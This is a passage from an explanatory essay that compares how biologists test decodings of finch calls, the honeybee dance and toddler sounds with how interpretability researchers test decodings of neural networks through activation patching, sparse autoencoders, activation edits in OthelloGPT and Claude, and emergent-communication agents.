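Calls of the same type sound alike, so a neuron could provide this information simply by responding to sound. To test this, Elie and Theunissen gradually moved calls into the wrong categories and measured how much information was lost. In 85.9 per cent of the informative neurons, the loss depended on the call-type labels as well as on acoustic similarity. However, adding the labels raised the share of variation explained only from about 61 to 64 per cent. The acoustic measure was a simple correlation between spectrograms, so a neuron that responds to sound in a more complicated way could account for this increase without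 representing how finches use the call.

Robotka, Thomas and colleagues (*Sparse ensemble neural code for a complete vocal repertoire*, 2023) decoded the activity of groups of 20 neurons recorded in freely moving finches. Their decoder correctly identified the call type, from ten options, 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. When they replaced the call types with categories from an algorithm that clustered calls by sound alone, accuracy fell to 38.0 per cent. The neurons' activity therefore matched the behavioural call types slightly better than the sound-based categories.

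But this decoder often mistook thuks for tets, which finches seldom did in the skipping task. The finches may have done better because they had about six seconds of calls to listen to and many more neurons to use. Other parts of the brain may also separate the two calls further. Because the decoder's mistakes differed from the finches', they are poor evidence of which calls a finch treats as alike.

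### A confusion matrix from the network's own use

A probe's mistakes have the same limitation, because the later layers of the network may tell apart two properties that the probe confuses.

Activation patching is a more direct test of which differences matter to a network. If swapping one activation for another leaves the output unchanged, the later layers treat the two as equivalent, at least in that context. Repeating the swap for every pair in a set produces a confusion matrix from the network's behavior, and the network doesn't have to be trained for the test.

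A language model's output is a probability for each possible next word. One common measure of how much these probabilities change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) × ln(P(w) / Q(w))

Here P(w) is the probability of word w before the swap, Q(w) is its probability afterwards, and the sum covers all words. The divergence is zero if the probabilities didn't change. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) notes that a larger divergence means someone could more reliably tell the two sets of probabilities apart. Reversing the roles of P and Q can change the result, so some researchers combine the values from both orders.

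In an invented example, an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 0 in texts about weather and 10 in texts about sport. The second is 0.5 after a plural subject and −0.5 after a singular one. The next word is always "is" or "are". The later layers use only the second number, which they multiply by 4 to get the log odds of "are".

| Activation | Topic | Subject | First number | Second number | Probability of "are" |
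|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Weather | Plural | 0 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| B | Weather | Singular | 0 | −0.5 | 0.12 |
| C | Sport | Plural | 10 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| D | Sport | Singular | 10 | −0.5 | 0.12 |

A and B are 1 unit apart, but replacing A with B gives a KL divergence of 1.52. A and C are 10 units apart, and replacing A with C changes nothing. A decoder that grouped activations by distance would put A with B and C with D, even though the later layers treat A like C and B like D.

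Researchers could use this to check labels the way Elie's team used the finches' mistakes, by testing whether the labels predict the effects of swaps better than the distance between activations does. In the example, "plural" and "singular" predict the effects perfectly, while "weather" and "sport" do not predict them at all.

The results would be harder to interpret in real networks. Whether a subject is plural matters just before a verb but may not matter elsewhere, so researchers would need to try each swap in many contexts. They would also need to swap only the activation at one word, or one feature, because swapping every activation in a layer would make the network produce the other input's output. KL divergence treats "big" and "large" as entirely different words, so it can count a change of wording as a change of meaning. Adding the probabilities of synonyms before comparing outputs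 would avoid this.

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) compares the two kinds of similarity for words with several meanings, measuring the distance between a word's activations in two contexts and the KL divergence between the resulting predictions. As the title indicates, predictions can diverge even as the activations become more alike. However, the study converts activations from intermediate layers directly into predictions, skipping the later layers. This suggests which words an activation supports, but it does not measure how those layers would have processed it.

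For small changes, researchers can estimate the effect on the output without trying each one. *FishBack* (2026), which describes a method of steering, uses an approximation of this form:

KL ≈ ½ × Δhᵀ G Δh

Δh is the change in the activation, and the matrix G describes how sensitive the output is to changes in each direction. In the example, G is zero for topic. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) tested such predictions in 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

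The approximation can fail for large changes. Lowering the second number in A from 0.5 to 0.4 gives a predicted divergence of 0.008 and an actual one of 0.009, but replacing A with B gives a predicted 0.84 and an actual 1.52. Researchers who want to know whether two quite different activations are interchangeable still have to swap them.

### Training features by their effect on the output

A standard sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations, so it prioritizes large differences whether or not the network uses them. Suppose an autoencoder could keep only one of the two numbers in the example and had to replace the other with its average. The squared error would be 0.25 if it kept the topic and 25 if it kept the subject. It would therefore keep the topic, and the network would give "is" and "are" equal probabilities in every sentence.

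Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained autoencoders to preserve the network's output instead. They replaced the original activation with the autoencoder's version, ran the remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the original output. Training minimised this divergence plus the usual penalty for using many features, while the network's own weights stayed fixed.

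They compared this method with standard training on GPT-2 small. They also tested a third version that penalized changes to the activations in later layers. The table compares three autoencoders that raised the model's prediction error by similar amounts from its original value of 3.139.

| What the autoencoder learned to match | Average features active at once | Total features in use | Increase in prediction error |
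|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Training on the output more than halved the number of features needed at once, but took 2 to 3.5 times as long. In automated tests, the features of the third version were at least as easy to interpret as the standard ones. Standard autoencoders therefore seem to use many features to represent differences that matter little to the output.

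The version trained only on the output produced nearly the right output, but the activations in later layers were much further from the original ones than with a standard autoencoder. Training it again from a different random start also produced quite different features. Many sets of features can lead to the same output, so matching the output does not show that an autoencoder has found the ones the network uses. The third version largely solved both problems. Its later activations were about as close to the originals as a standard autoencoder's, and its features were similar across random starts.

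Training on KL divergence also makes it less useful as a test, because a low divergence is then a sign that training worked. Researchers need other evidence that the individual features are right. For instance, they could amplify one feature at a time and check whether the effect matches its label. Braun and colleagues argue that KL divergence is still a sensible training target, because a good explanation should account for as much of the network's performance as possible.

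Later work has found a way to do this kind of training with less computation. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) trains on ordinary reconstruction first and adds KL divergence only for the last 25 million words or word pieces, 0.5 to 10 per cent of a typical training run. This did slightly better than training on the output from the start. The method keeps the reconstruction penalty throughout because training on KL divergence alone tends to make reconstruction worse.

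*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes the opposite approach and adjusts the model to work better with the autoencoder. This makes sense if people are going to use the adjusted model, but the results are weaker evidence about the original model. Elie's evidence would have been weaker in a similar way if she had taught her finches to follow her dictionary before testing whether they agreed with it.

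## The honeybee dance: predicting the receiver's errors

The zebra finches in Elie's task made their mistakes unprompted. Researchers can also cause a mistake deliberately, after working out which mistake their decoding predicts. Biologists have done this most successfully with the honeybee's dance, because its proposed meaning is a place. A bee that misreads the dance should miss that place by a predictable angle or distance, so researchers can count the bees that arrive at the predicted wrong location.

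### Decoding a dance

In the 1940s the ethologist Karl von Frisch worked out how the movements of a returning forager relate to the food it has found. The forager dances on the vertical comb inside the dark hive. It runs forward while wagging its body from side to side, circles back to where it started, and repeats this many times. The angle of the waggle run from straight up equals the angle between the food and the sun's compass direction, as seen from the hive. The run lasts longer when the food is further away. So

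bearing of food = bearing of sun + angle of waggle run, clockwise from straight up

Suppose the sun is at a bearing of 150°, and a bee's waggle runs point 60° to the right of vertical and last half a second. The food is then at 210°, roughly south-southwest.

To work out the distance to food from a dance, researchers have to know how bees dance in that particular place. *Dancing Honey bee Robot Elicits Dance-Following and Recruits Foragers* (Landgraf, Bierbach and colleagues, 2018) used recordings of live dancers whose waggle runs averaged 0.44 seconds for food 230 metres away. If duration is proportional to distance, a half-second run means about 260 metres. But in another landscape, each waggle corresponded to about 60 metres. Bees waggle about 13 times a second, so a half-second run there would mean about 390 metres. *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects* also reports that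 the relation between duration and distance varies between environments, and *Honey bees communicate distance via non-linear waggle duration functions* reports that it isn't quite linear.

### The odour objection

In 1967 Adrian Wenner and Dennis Johnson accepted that the dance correlates with the food's location, but doubted that other bees use this information. A forager comes home smelling of the food and of the plants around it. Wenner and Johnson proposed that recruits learn this mixture of odours, leave the hive, move 200 metres or more downwind, and search for the source of the odours.

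Von Frisch had evidence that recruits fly in the danced direction. In one experiment he trained foragers to visit food 600 metres east of the hive, then set out seven scented plates without food, 550 metres from the hive and 15° apart. Recruits mostly visited the plates in the direction of the food. However, the foragers had been to the place they danced about and carried its smell, so the dance and the odours both indicated the same place.

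His other tests had a similar weakness. When foragers had to fly around a mountain ridge or a tall building, they danced the straight-line direction, and recruits flew over the top. The recruits were therefore unlikely to be following a scent trail left by the foragers, but they could still have been searching for the smell of the destination. Von Frisch also laid the hive flat and hid the sky, which disoriented the dances, and recruits searched in all directions. Wells and Wenner (1973), in *Do Honey Bees Have a Language?*, did something similar and found that recruits still reached the feeding stations, although about 97 per cent of the marked foragers' dances had no discernible direction.

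Wenner found results that the dance hypothesis did not predict. He put four feeding stations in a line, 200 to 500 metres from two hives. Foragers from one hive visited only the furthest station, while foragers from the other visited all four. If recruits from the first hive followed the dances, most should have gone to the furthest station. Only 9 per cent did, and 85 per cent went to the two middle stations. Recruits from the second hive showed the same distribution. Von Frisch, discussing a similar experiment, replied that recruits flying low in a strong wind had smelled the nearer stations on the way and stopped there.

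Wells and Wenner described an even clearer success for the odour hypothesis. They fed foragers scented sugar water at two sites on one day. On a later day, they put unscented sugar water at those sites and scented sugar water at a third site between them, which no bee from the hive had visited. Over four repetitions, they caught 25 and 8 new recruits at the two sites the foragers were visiting, and 224 at the third.

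They also criticised other researchers for concentrating on successful recruits. In one experiment by James Gould and colleagues, 277 bees attended dances, but only 37 reached a feeding station, and 12 of those went to the station in the opposite direction. A split of 25 to 12 would be fairly unlikely if recruits chose at random. But Wells and Wenner could attribute it to a difference in smell between the stations, and nobody could prove there was none.

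### Making bees misread the dance

Gould's *Honey Bee Recruitment* (1975) describes how he separated the dance from the odours. He made recruits misread the dance, so that it would direct them to a place the foragers had not visited.

In the dark, a dancer treats straight up as the direction of the sun, and so do the bees that follow it. If a lamp is bright enough, they treat it as the sun instead. Three small simple eyes on top of the head, called ocelli, affect how sensitive bees are to light. Gould painted over the foragers' ocelli, so they needed a much brighter lamp to orient by it. He then set the lamp to an intermediate brightness at which the painted foragers still danced relative to gravity, while the unpainted recruits read the dance relative to the lamp.

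The recruits should therefore misjudge the direction by exactly the angle between the lamp and the vertical:

predicted bearing = bearing of sun + angle of waggle run − angle of lamp

In an invented example, the sun is at 180° and the foragers are visiting food at 240°, so they dance 60° to the right of vertical.

| Position of lamp | Angle of dance relative to lamp | Bearing predicted from the dance | Bearing predicted from odour |
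|---|---|---|---|
| Straight up | 60° right | 240° | 240° |
| 40° to the right | 20° right | 200° | 240° |
| 40° to the left | 100° right | 280° | 240° |

The experiment would have the same flaw as von Frisch's if the lamp were straight up. When the lamp is to one side, the dance hypothesis predicts that recruits will go to a particular wrong place, and the odour hypothesis gives no reason to expect them there. Gould found that recruits went mainly to the stations the dance hypothesis predicted, and that their destination changed when he moved the lamp.

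An unnoticed difference in smell between stations cannot explain this result, because moving a lamp inside the hive does not change how a field smells. Odour on the foragers' bodies cannot explain it either, since the foragers kept visiting the same food. The experiment does not show that recruits always rely on the dance, and it tested direction, not distance.

Wenner continued to reject the dance hypothesis for decades, but most biologists accepted it. *How Animals Communicate* accuses Wenner of attacking a straw man, since von Frisch had already shown that odours are important in recruiting bees. It also credits the criticism with prompting better experiments.

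### Replacing the dancer with a robot

A mechanical dancer has never visited food, so it cannot bring back the smell of a place. Several early models failed to recruit bees. Axel Michelsen and colleagues reported the first success in 1989 and then improved their robot. *How honeybees perceive communication dances, studied by means of a mechanical model* (Michelsen, Andersen and colleagues, 1992) describes a brass body coated in beeswax, with a piece of razor blade for wings. The robot waggled, buzzed and released drops of scented sugar water, while a computer adjusted its angle every three minutes as the sun moved.

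To test direction, the team placed eight baits with the same scent in a circle 370 metres from the hive. On two consecutive days with the same wind, they had the robot dance to indicate directions 90° apart. About 80 per cent of the 55 bees they counted were at the bait the robot had indicated, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected if bees chose at random.

The robot conveyed distance less well. In two trials with the robot indicating 1,500 metres, 20 and 36 per cent of the bees appeared at baits at least 1,000 metres away. When it indicated 250 metres, the figures were 4 and 7 per cent. The indicated distance clearly had some effect, but most bees searched close to the hive in both cases. Live dancers recruited 5 to 10 times as many bees as the robot did.

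The team could program dances that no live bee would perform. In one, the waggle run pointed one way and the dance's overall path pointed the opposite way. About half the bees went in the direction of the waggle run and fewer than a tenth went in the opposite direction, so bees seem to read the waggle run rather than the overall path.

Landgraf and colleagues object that Michelsen's team did not film bees following the robot or track them afterwards, and that scent may have guided recruits to the baits. Scent could explain why bees stopped at a bait, but not why they chose one direction, because all eight baits had the same scent. A more serious limitation is that the bees were unmarked, so the team may have counted some more than once, which would make the count of 55 bees weaker evidence than it seems.

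Landgraf and colleagues used their own robot, filming 80 cases of bees following its dances and tracking eight flights by four bees. One bee that had previously fed at only one site followed 31 waggle runs for another, flew there first and then returned to the familiar site. Another started roughly in the danced direction but turned towards a place it already knew. Bees that had not followed the robot closely before a flight went straight to a familiar site. The team calls these numbers anecdotal.

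### Moving the recruit

In *The flight paths of honeybees recruited by the waggle dance*, Riley, Greggers and colleagues (2005) attached radar transponders to bees that had followed live dancers. Bees that started at the hive flew more or less straight to the area around a feeder 200 metres away, then began to search. The team carried other bees up to 250 metres from the hive before releasing them. A bee following the dance's distance and direction from there should miss the food by the distance it had been carried, and these bees did fly to roughly the predicted empty spot.

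Radar also helps explain why Wenner found odour so important. In later tracking experiments with unscented feeders, only three of several hundred recruits landed on one. In an earlier experiment by Wells and Wenner, foragers made 1,374 trips to unscented feeders and only five recruits arrived. This is about what we would expect if the dance brings bees to the right area and they need a smell to find the food, but Wells and Wenner took it as evidence against the dance. Their experiment counted arrivals at the dish, so it could not detect bees searching nearby.

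Displacing recruits can also test whether the dance gives them an instruction, such as "fly 384 metres at a bearing of 60°", or identifies a place on a mental map. In *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) released recruits at five distant sites. An instruction would lead them to a different "virtual" food location from each site, while a map would let them correct their course towards the real one.

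The recruits first flew roughly as the dance indicated. During the search that followed, some came closer to the real food than to the virtual food. These were 17 and 28 per cent of the recruits released at the two sites west of the hive, and 45, 69 and 94 per cent of those released at the three sites east of the food. Wang and colleagues conclude that recruits get both messages from the dance.

The numbers are less decisive than they look because, for bees released east of the food, the hive was also to the west. A bee that began drifting home while it searched could pass near the food by accident. The team excluded the final straight flight home, but that may not remove all of this drift. Releasing bees where the food and the hive lie in clearly different directions would be a better test. Recruits from a distant hive did not know the area and mostly circled near the release site. This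 is further evidence against a pure instruction, because an instruction to fly a certain distance in a certain direction should have worked there too.

### How precisely followers read the dance

A single waggle run is a poor guide to distance. In the recordings that Landgraf and colleagues used, runs for food 230 metres away lasted 0.44 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16 seconds, which corresponds to an error of about 84 metres. If errors in successive runs are independent, averaging eight runs reduces the error to about 30 metres.

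Recruits seem to do something like averaging across waggle runs. For a feeder 387 metres away, researchers plotted the location indicated by each run and the radar positions of searching recruits. Half of the indicated locations fell within an area of 16,280 square metres, while half of the recruits' positions fell within 5,810 square metres, about a third of that area. Simulations suggested that averaging eight runs would give bees most of the benefit. Recruits may also use their knowledge of the landscape, since those looking for a feeder on a gravel road searched along the road.

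In *The audience shapes the information content of the honey bee waggle dance*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed bees from the area where foragers dance. With fewer followers, dancers varied more in the angle and duration of their runs, apparently because they moved around looking for an audience. A researcher who measured the code's precision only when dancers had few followers would underestimate it.

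### Forced errors in networks

Gould's design requires an intervention for which rival decodings predict different outputs. Researchers work out each prediction in advance, then vary the intervention to see whether the error changes as predicted. This is a stricter test than amplifying a "bridge" feature and checking whether the text becomes more about bridges, because many wrong decodings would also predict that result.

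An experiment with the board game Othello comes close to this design. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from millions of randomly generated games. The model learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly without being given the board.

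The model might have been tracking the board internally, or it might have learned which moves tend to follow which others. Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations. The best probes misread about 1.7 per cent of squares, while probes of a random network misread roughly a quarter. This showed that the activations contained information about the board state but, as with the dance, did not show that anything used it.

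They therefore changed the activations until the probe's output changed for one square. Suppose a row has two black discs followed by an empty square. Black cannot use this row to play on the empty square, because there is no white disc to trap. If the researchers change the middle disc to white in the model's activations, the move becomes legal on the edited board but stays illegal in the actual game. A model that uses the internal board should now treat the move as legal.

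Li and colleagues tested 1,000 such edits. For each one, they counted the legal moves on the edited board and took the same number of the model's top moves. They then counted how many illegal moves this set included and how many legal moves it left out.

| Edited board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Could occur in a game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Could not occur in a game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

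The low scores without the edit show that changing one disc leaves most legal moves the same. So each test depended on only one or two moves, but the model got nearly all of them right across many boards. The impossible boards are especially useful because no sequence of legal moves leads to them, so a model that had only memorised which moves follow which sequences would have no basis for predicting moves on them.

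The experiment did not establish how the model represents the discs. Li and colleagues had labelled them black and white, and linear probes did badly with those labels. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that linear probes work well if the labels are "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Adding the corresponding directions changed the model's moves about as reliably as the original method. The two sets of labels predict the same errors on any one turn, but adding the same direction on different players' turns can distinguish them, because "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next.

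Other critics question how general the model's knowledge of the game is. A 2024 LessWrong post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argues that the model computes the board from many local rules rather than one general procedure. Editing the model's representation of the board cannot test this, because the edit comes after the model has computed it. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether models treat different move sequences that reach the same position as equivalent. A model trained on random games did well, but one trained on real tournament games did not.

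### Changing a planned rhyme

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for similar errors in a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with a line ending in "starving rabbit". The model could have chosen the rhyme only when it reached the last word, or it could have chosen the rhyme earlier and written the line to lead up to it.

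The team found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they also added a "green" feature, it wrote a line about freeing the carrot from the garden's green, although "green" does not rhyme with the first line. Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word about 70 per cent of the time.

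This prediction was specific, since the model could have ended the line with thousands of other words. The rest of the line also changed to lead up to the new ending, which is evidence against the idea that the model works out only the next word at each step. The result is weaker evidence against a simpler effect of steering, in which a model pushed towards "green" might start writing about gardens and then end on "green" because it fits. The switch to "habit" is harder to explain that way, because the team only suppressed "rabbit" and had already identified "habit" as the alternative.

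The same work includes a test with several predicted errors. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin", and features for Texas were active as it computed the answer. Replacing these with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", and using features for Georgia changed it to "Atlanta". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain those answers.

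Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also often had to set features well beyond their usual values, so these experiments have the same problem as an alarm call played too loudly. Planning may not be general, since Jatin Nainani and colleagues, in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), found that the smaller model Gemma 2 2B improvised on the same rhyming task.

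None of these network experiments has an equivalent of Gould's lamp, which he could move by any angle to produce an error of the same size. Features that represent quantities would allow a similar test. Suppose a researcher thinks a direction in a model's activations represents latitude. Madrid is at about 40° north, Rome at 42°, Paris at 49° and London at 51.5°. Moving Madrid's activation north by 5° should make the model answer that Madrid is north of Rome but south of Paris. Moving it by 10° should put Madrid north of Paris too, but still south of London. If the direction merely makes the model more likely to answer "Madrid", the model will also name Madrid more often when asked which city is further south.

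## Trying the decoder where the answer is known

Suppose researchers edit a model's activations to move Madrid north, and the model's answers don't change. The model might not store latitude as a direction, or the researchers might have picked the wrong direction. They could tell which more easily if they had already tried their method on a system whose correct decoding they knew. This is called a *known-answer test*.

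The value of such a test depends on whether the known system is easier or harder to decode than the unknown one. Suppose that before the test, we think a decoder has an even chance of working on the unknown system. The chances of passing in this table are invented, and the last two columns follow from them.

| Known system | Chance of passing if the decoder works on the unknown system | Chance of passing if it doesn't | Chance that it works, after a pass | Chance that it works, after a failure |
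|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Harder | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |

If the known system is easier to decode than the target system, passing the test is very weak evidence that a decoder works, because many poor decoders would pass too, but failing is strong evidence against it. If the known system is harder, passing is strong evidence for the decoder, and failing counts less against it.

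Biologists have no fully decoded animal species to test their methods on, so they sometimes use humans. *Lessons learned in animal acoustic cognition through comparisons with humans* imagines alien researchers who study human speech the way people study animals. The aliens record an American saying "Mary will marry Will. Will will marry Mary." In the speaker's dialect, "Mary" and "marry" sound the same. The only clear boundary in the recording is the silence between the sentences, so the aliens would probably count two units and miss the words.

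### Toddlers as a test case

Mor Taub, Yossi Yovel and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *The challenge of decoding animal communication using AI*, published in *Current Biology* in September 2026. Yovel is the zoologist who criticised the elephant study. The team wanted to check the common assumption that physically similar sounds also seem similar to the animals that hear them. *From Cacophony to Communication* (2026), the abstract of a talk by Yovel, explains why toddlers are useful for this. Their sounds are not yet language, but the receivers are people, and researchers know something about how people perceive these sounds.

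According to the Israeli science site Hayadan (2026), the team used a small set of recordings of toddlers who could not yet speak. The toddlers were in distress, calling for a parent or asking for food. The team compared a standard acoustic method with two neural networks, one trained on animal sounds and one on adult speech, to see whether any grouped the recordings by context.

The code for the study, yoavram-lab's *VoxSpace*, shows how such a comparison works. Each network turns a recording into a list of 768 numbers at each of 13 layers, with no extra training on toddlers. One measure is the *silhouette score*, which for a single recording is

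s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the recording's average distance from others in its own category, and b is its average distance from those in the nearest other category. For example, if a request for food is on average 0.3 from other requests for food and 0.4 from cries of distress, the nearest other category, its score is 0.25. If the distances were swapped, its score would be −0.25. The other measure predicts a recording's label from the labels of the one, three or five recordings closest to it. The standard method does the same with spectrograms, after shifting them in time to line them up.

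The networks did better than the standard method, but their groups did not consistently match the contexts. They separated some sounds with similar messages and grouped others with different messages. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study uses babies to find why AI fails to truly understand* reports that people heard increasing urgency in a sequence of a toddler's sounds, apparently from subtle changes in the sound. None of the models put the sounds in order of urgency.

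I find the result on urgency more convincing than the one on contexts. If people can hear urgency in the recordings, the information is there and the networks failed to detect it. But even if we know that a toddler wanted food, the sound may not contain that information. *Babies' cries alone don't convey what they want* (Young, 2024) describes a French study in which neither AI nor specially trained listeners could work out from the sound why a baby was crying. If toddlers' requests for food were like that, even the best decoder would fail.

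Yovel's abstract describes toddler sounds as forming robust groups in human perception. But according to the code's description, the networks should separate adult speech well and toddler sounds poorly, which would support the claim that understanding toddlers depends on context as well as sound. The fairest target for the networks is therefore the score of people who hear only the recordings.

Whether a decoder is right also depends on the choice of categories. yoavram-lab tests seven classes of sound as well as broader contexts, and the class labels include "ABA" and "IMA", which match the Hebrew words for dad and mum. A decoder that put these in separate groups would be right about the classes but wrong about the context, which is calling for a parent in both cases.

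Hayadan stresses that the study is short, used a small sample and does not prove that AI cannot decode animal communication. The team tested no animals. Toddlers may be harder to decode than some animals, because their sounds are still developing, whereas adult vervets have a few distinct alarm calls. The study is good evidence against assuming that similar sounds have similar meanings, but it provides little evidence of how often that assumption fails in other species.

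### Signals that nobody uses

Computer scientists can create new communication systems by training artificial agents to play a game in which they can send each other symbols. Nobody decides in advance what the symbols mean. But researchers can record everything the agents see, then replay a game with a different message and measure what changes.

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) shows how a decoder can find meaning in messages that have no effect. Two agents each chose an action, and each agent's reward depended on both choices. The rewards changed every round, and both agents could see them. Before acting, each agent could send the other a symbol.

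To check whether the agents were communicating, the team measured *speaker consistency*, which is how much a message m reduces uncertainty about the sender's own next action a:

SC = Σ p(a, m) × log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

The measure is zero if messages and actions are unrelated. It was clearly above zero, and one agent seemed to be announcing its next action. The team then trained new agents whose messages were replaced with random symbols before the other agent saw them. The table shows the results when each agent had two possible actions.

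| How the team trained the agents | Speaker consistency |
|---|---|
| Normally | 0.202 |
| With scrambled messages | 0.198 |
| With no training of the part that chooses messages | 0.171 |
| With separate networks for actions and messages | 0.028 |

The messages predicted actions just as well when they could not have helped any agent, because each agent used the same layers to choose its action and its message. By the last shared layer, inputs that led to different actions had quite different activations, so the part of the network that chose messages tended to choose different messages for them even without training.

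The team also changed the messages in normally trained agents. This had almost no effect on the receiver in 89 per cent of games with two actions and 99.9 per cent of games with eight. The receiver could already predict the sender's action fairly well from the rewards, so the message added little.

A biologist who had only recorded these agents might have published a small dictionary. Probes can mislead in the same way.

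Lowe and colleagues also describe the opposite mistake. Suppose a sender always announces its action truthfully, and the receiver always makes the best reply. The rewards change from game to game, so the best reply to "left" is sometimes "left" and sometimes "right". Over many games, the receiver chooses each action half the time after either message, so the message and the reply are uncorrelated. Yet in many individual games, changing the message would change the reply. To detect this effect, researchers have to compare different messages within the same game, just as they would have to compare vervets' responses separately on the ground and in trees.

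Replacing the messages with zeros is not a good test either, because it gives the receiver an input it has never encountered. This could disrupt its behaviour even if the messages contained nothing useful. Lowe and colleagues recommend replacing a message with others the sender might have sent.

*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) describes a method that finds patterns in agents' messages and links them to properties of what the agents observed. These links are evidence about the sender, so researchers still need to test the receiver. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) notes that most studies do not check whether agents interpret messages the same way, as long as they coordinate successfully.

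### Translating an invented code into English

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, tried to translate agents' messages without any examples of correct translations. In their game, a sender saw a photograph and described it with six symbols from a set of 64. The receiver then had to pick that photograph out of ten. Trained pairs succeeded 71 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the version of the game, compared with about 14 per cent for untrained pairs.

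The team started with a model that had learned English from a large body of text. They trained it further on the agents' messages and human captions of photographs, without indicating which message went with which caption. The model learned partly by *back-translation*, in which it translates a message into English, translates the result back, and is adjusted to reduce any differences from the original message.

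People had written captions for the photographs, so the team could check the translations against them. They used BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of words it shares with a reference. Each photograph had five captions, and the team took the best match among them.

| Source of the messages | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Trained agents, four versions of the game | 6.1 to 9.2 |
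| Untrained agents | 0.07 |
| Chinese captions | 5.7 |

A score of 9 is very poor for ordinary translation, but the same method scored even lower on Chinese, a real language, which shows how hard the task is. The Chinese collection was fairly small, so its lower score does not mean that the agents' code is easier to translate.

The comparison with untrained agents is less useful than it seems. Their messages were almost random, so the translation model may have produced English too poor to match any caption. By contrast, any fluent caption shares some words, such as "a man standing in a", with many others. A better baseline would be the match between the trained agents' translations and captions of the wrong photographs.

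Another measure compared each translation directly with its photograph. Real captions scored 0.29, translations from untrained agents 0.15, and translations from trained agents 0.18 to 0.19. Training therefore closed only about 20 to 30% of the gap between the untrained agents' translations and real captions. The trained agents' translations often got the main subject right but invented details, such as adding "and a mouse" to a scene without one.

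A translation can match a human description of a photograph well and still miss the information the receiver needs. In one version of the game, all ten photographs showed the same kind of thing, such as giraffes, so "giraffe" would not have helped the receiver choose. Levy and colleagues suspect that these agents used features such as the camera angle, the background or the size of the object. Yet the translations scored 7.4, the second-best result of the four versions. The team suggests translating messages into English and back, then testing whether the receiver still chooses the right photograph.

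The researchers hope the work will encourage similar attempts with animals. Those would be much harder, because the translation model had learned from captions of the same sort of photographs that the agents were describing, and nobody can assemble a similar collection of English sentences about whatever whales communicate about. The agents also saw the photographs through a network already trained to recognise objects that people have names for.

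### Networks built from a known program

Interpretability researchers can go further and build the answer into a network. David Lindner and colleagues did this with *Tracr* (2023), a tool that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. For example, the program might calculate, at each position in a text, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". Because the researchers wrote the program, they know what each part of the network does, so they can check whether an interpretability method finds it.

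Tracr gives each variable in the program its own place in the activations and sets most weights to zero. Networks that learn from data tend to spread each variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables. A method that analyzes neurons one at a time could therefore do well on Tracr networks and badly on learned ones.

*InterpBench* (2024), by Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, contains networks whose circuits are known but whose weights look more like those of ordinary trained networks. To build one, the team chose a program and assigned its variables to particular parts of a transformer. They then trained the transformer so that copying the activations of a variable's part from one input to another would change the output as it would in the program, while swapping activations outside the planned circuit would leave the output unchanged.

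The InterpBench networks were trained to respond correctly when activations are swapped, which gives an advantage to methods that search for circuits by making such swaps. In an ordinary network, a swap might also affect backup pathways that training removed from the InterpBench networks.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark by Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, includes an InterpBench model and four ordinary language models. One part tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding a particular variable, such as whether to carry a one in two-digit addition. The best method for finding variables learned a direction from labelled examples of what each swap should do. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons.

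Nobody knows whether the proposed variable exists in the ordinary models. If no method finds "carry the one" in a model, the methods may be bad, or the model may add without carrying. Only tests on the planted network, where the variable is known to exist, can distinguish between these explanations.

### Sparse autoencoders and planted features

Sparse autoencoders are easier to test because they need only activations, which researchers can make artificially. Korznikov and colleagues, who compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random ones, also tested them on artificial data. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them together at varying strengths. A successful autoencoder should recover the original 3,200 directions.

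They tested four popular designs and gave each the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once. They scored recovery by the cosine similarity between each planted direction and the most similar one the autoencoder had learned, where 1 is a perfect match. By my estimate, the closest of 3,200 random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.35 to a planted one, so values above 0.8 are very unlikely to be luck.

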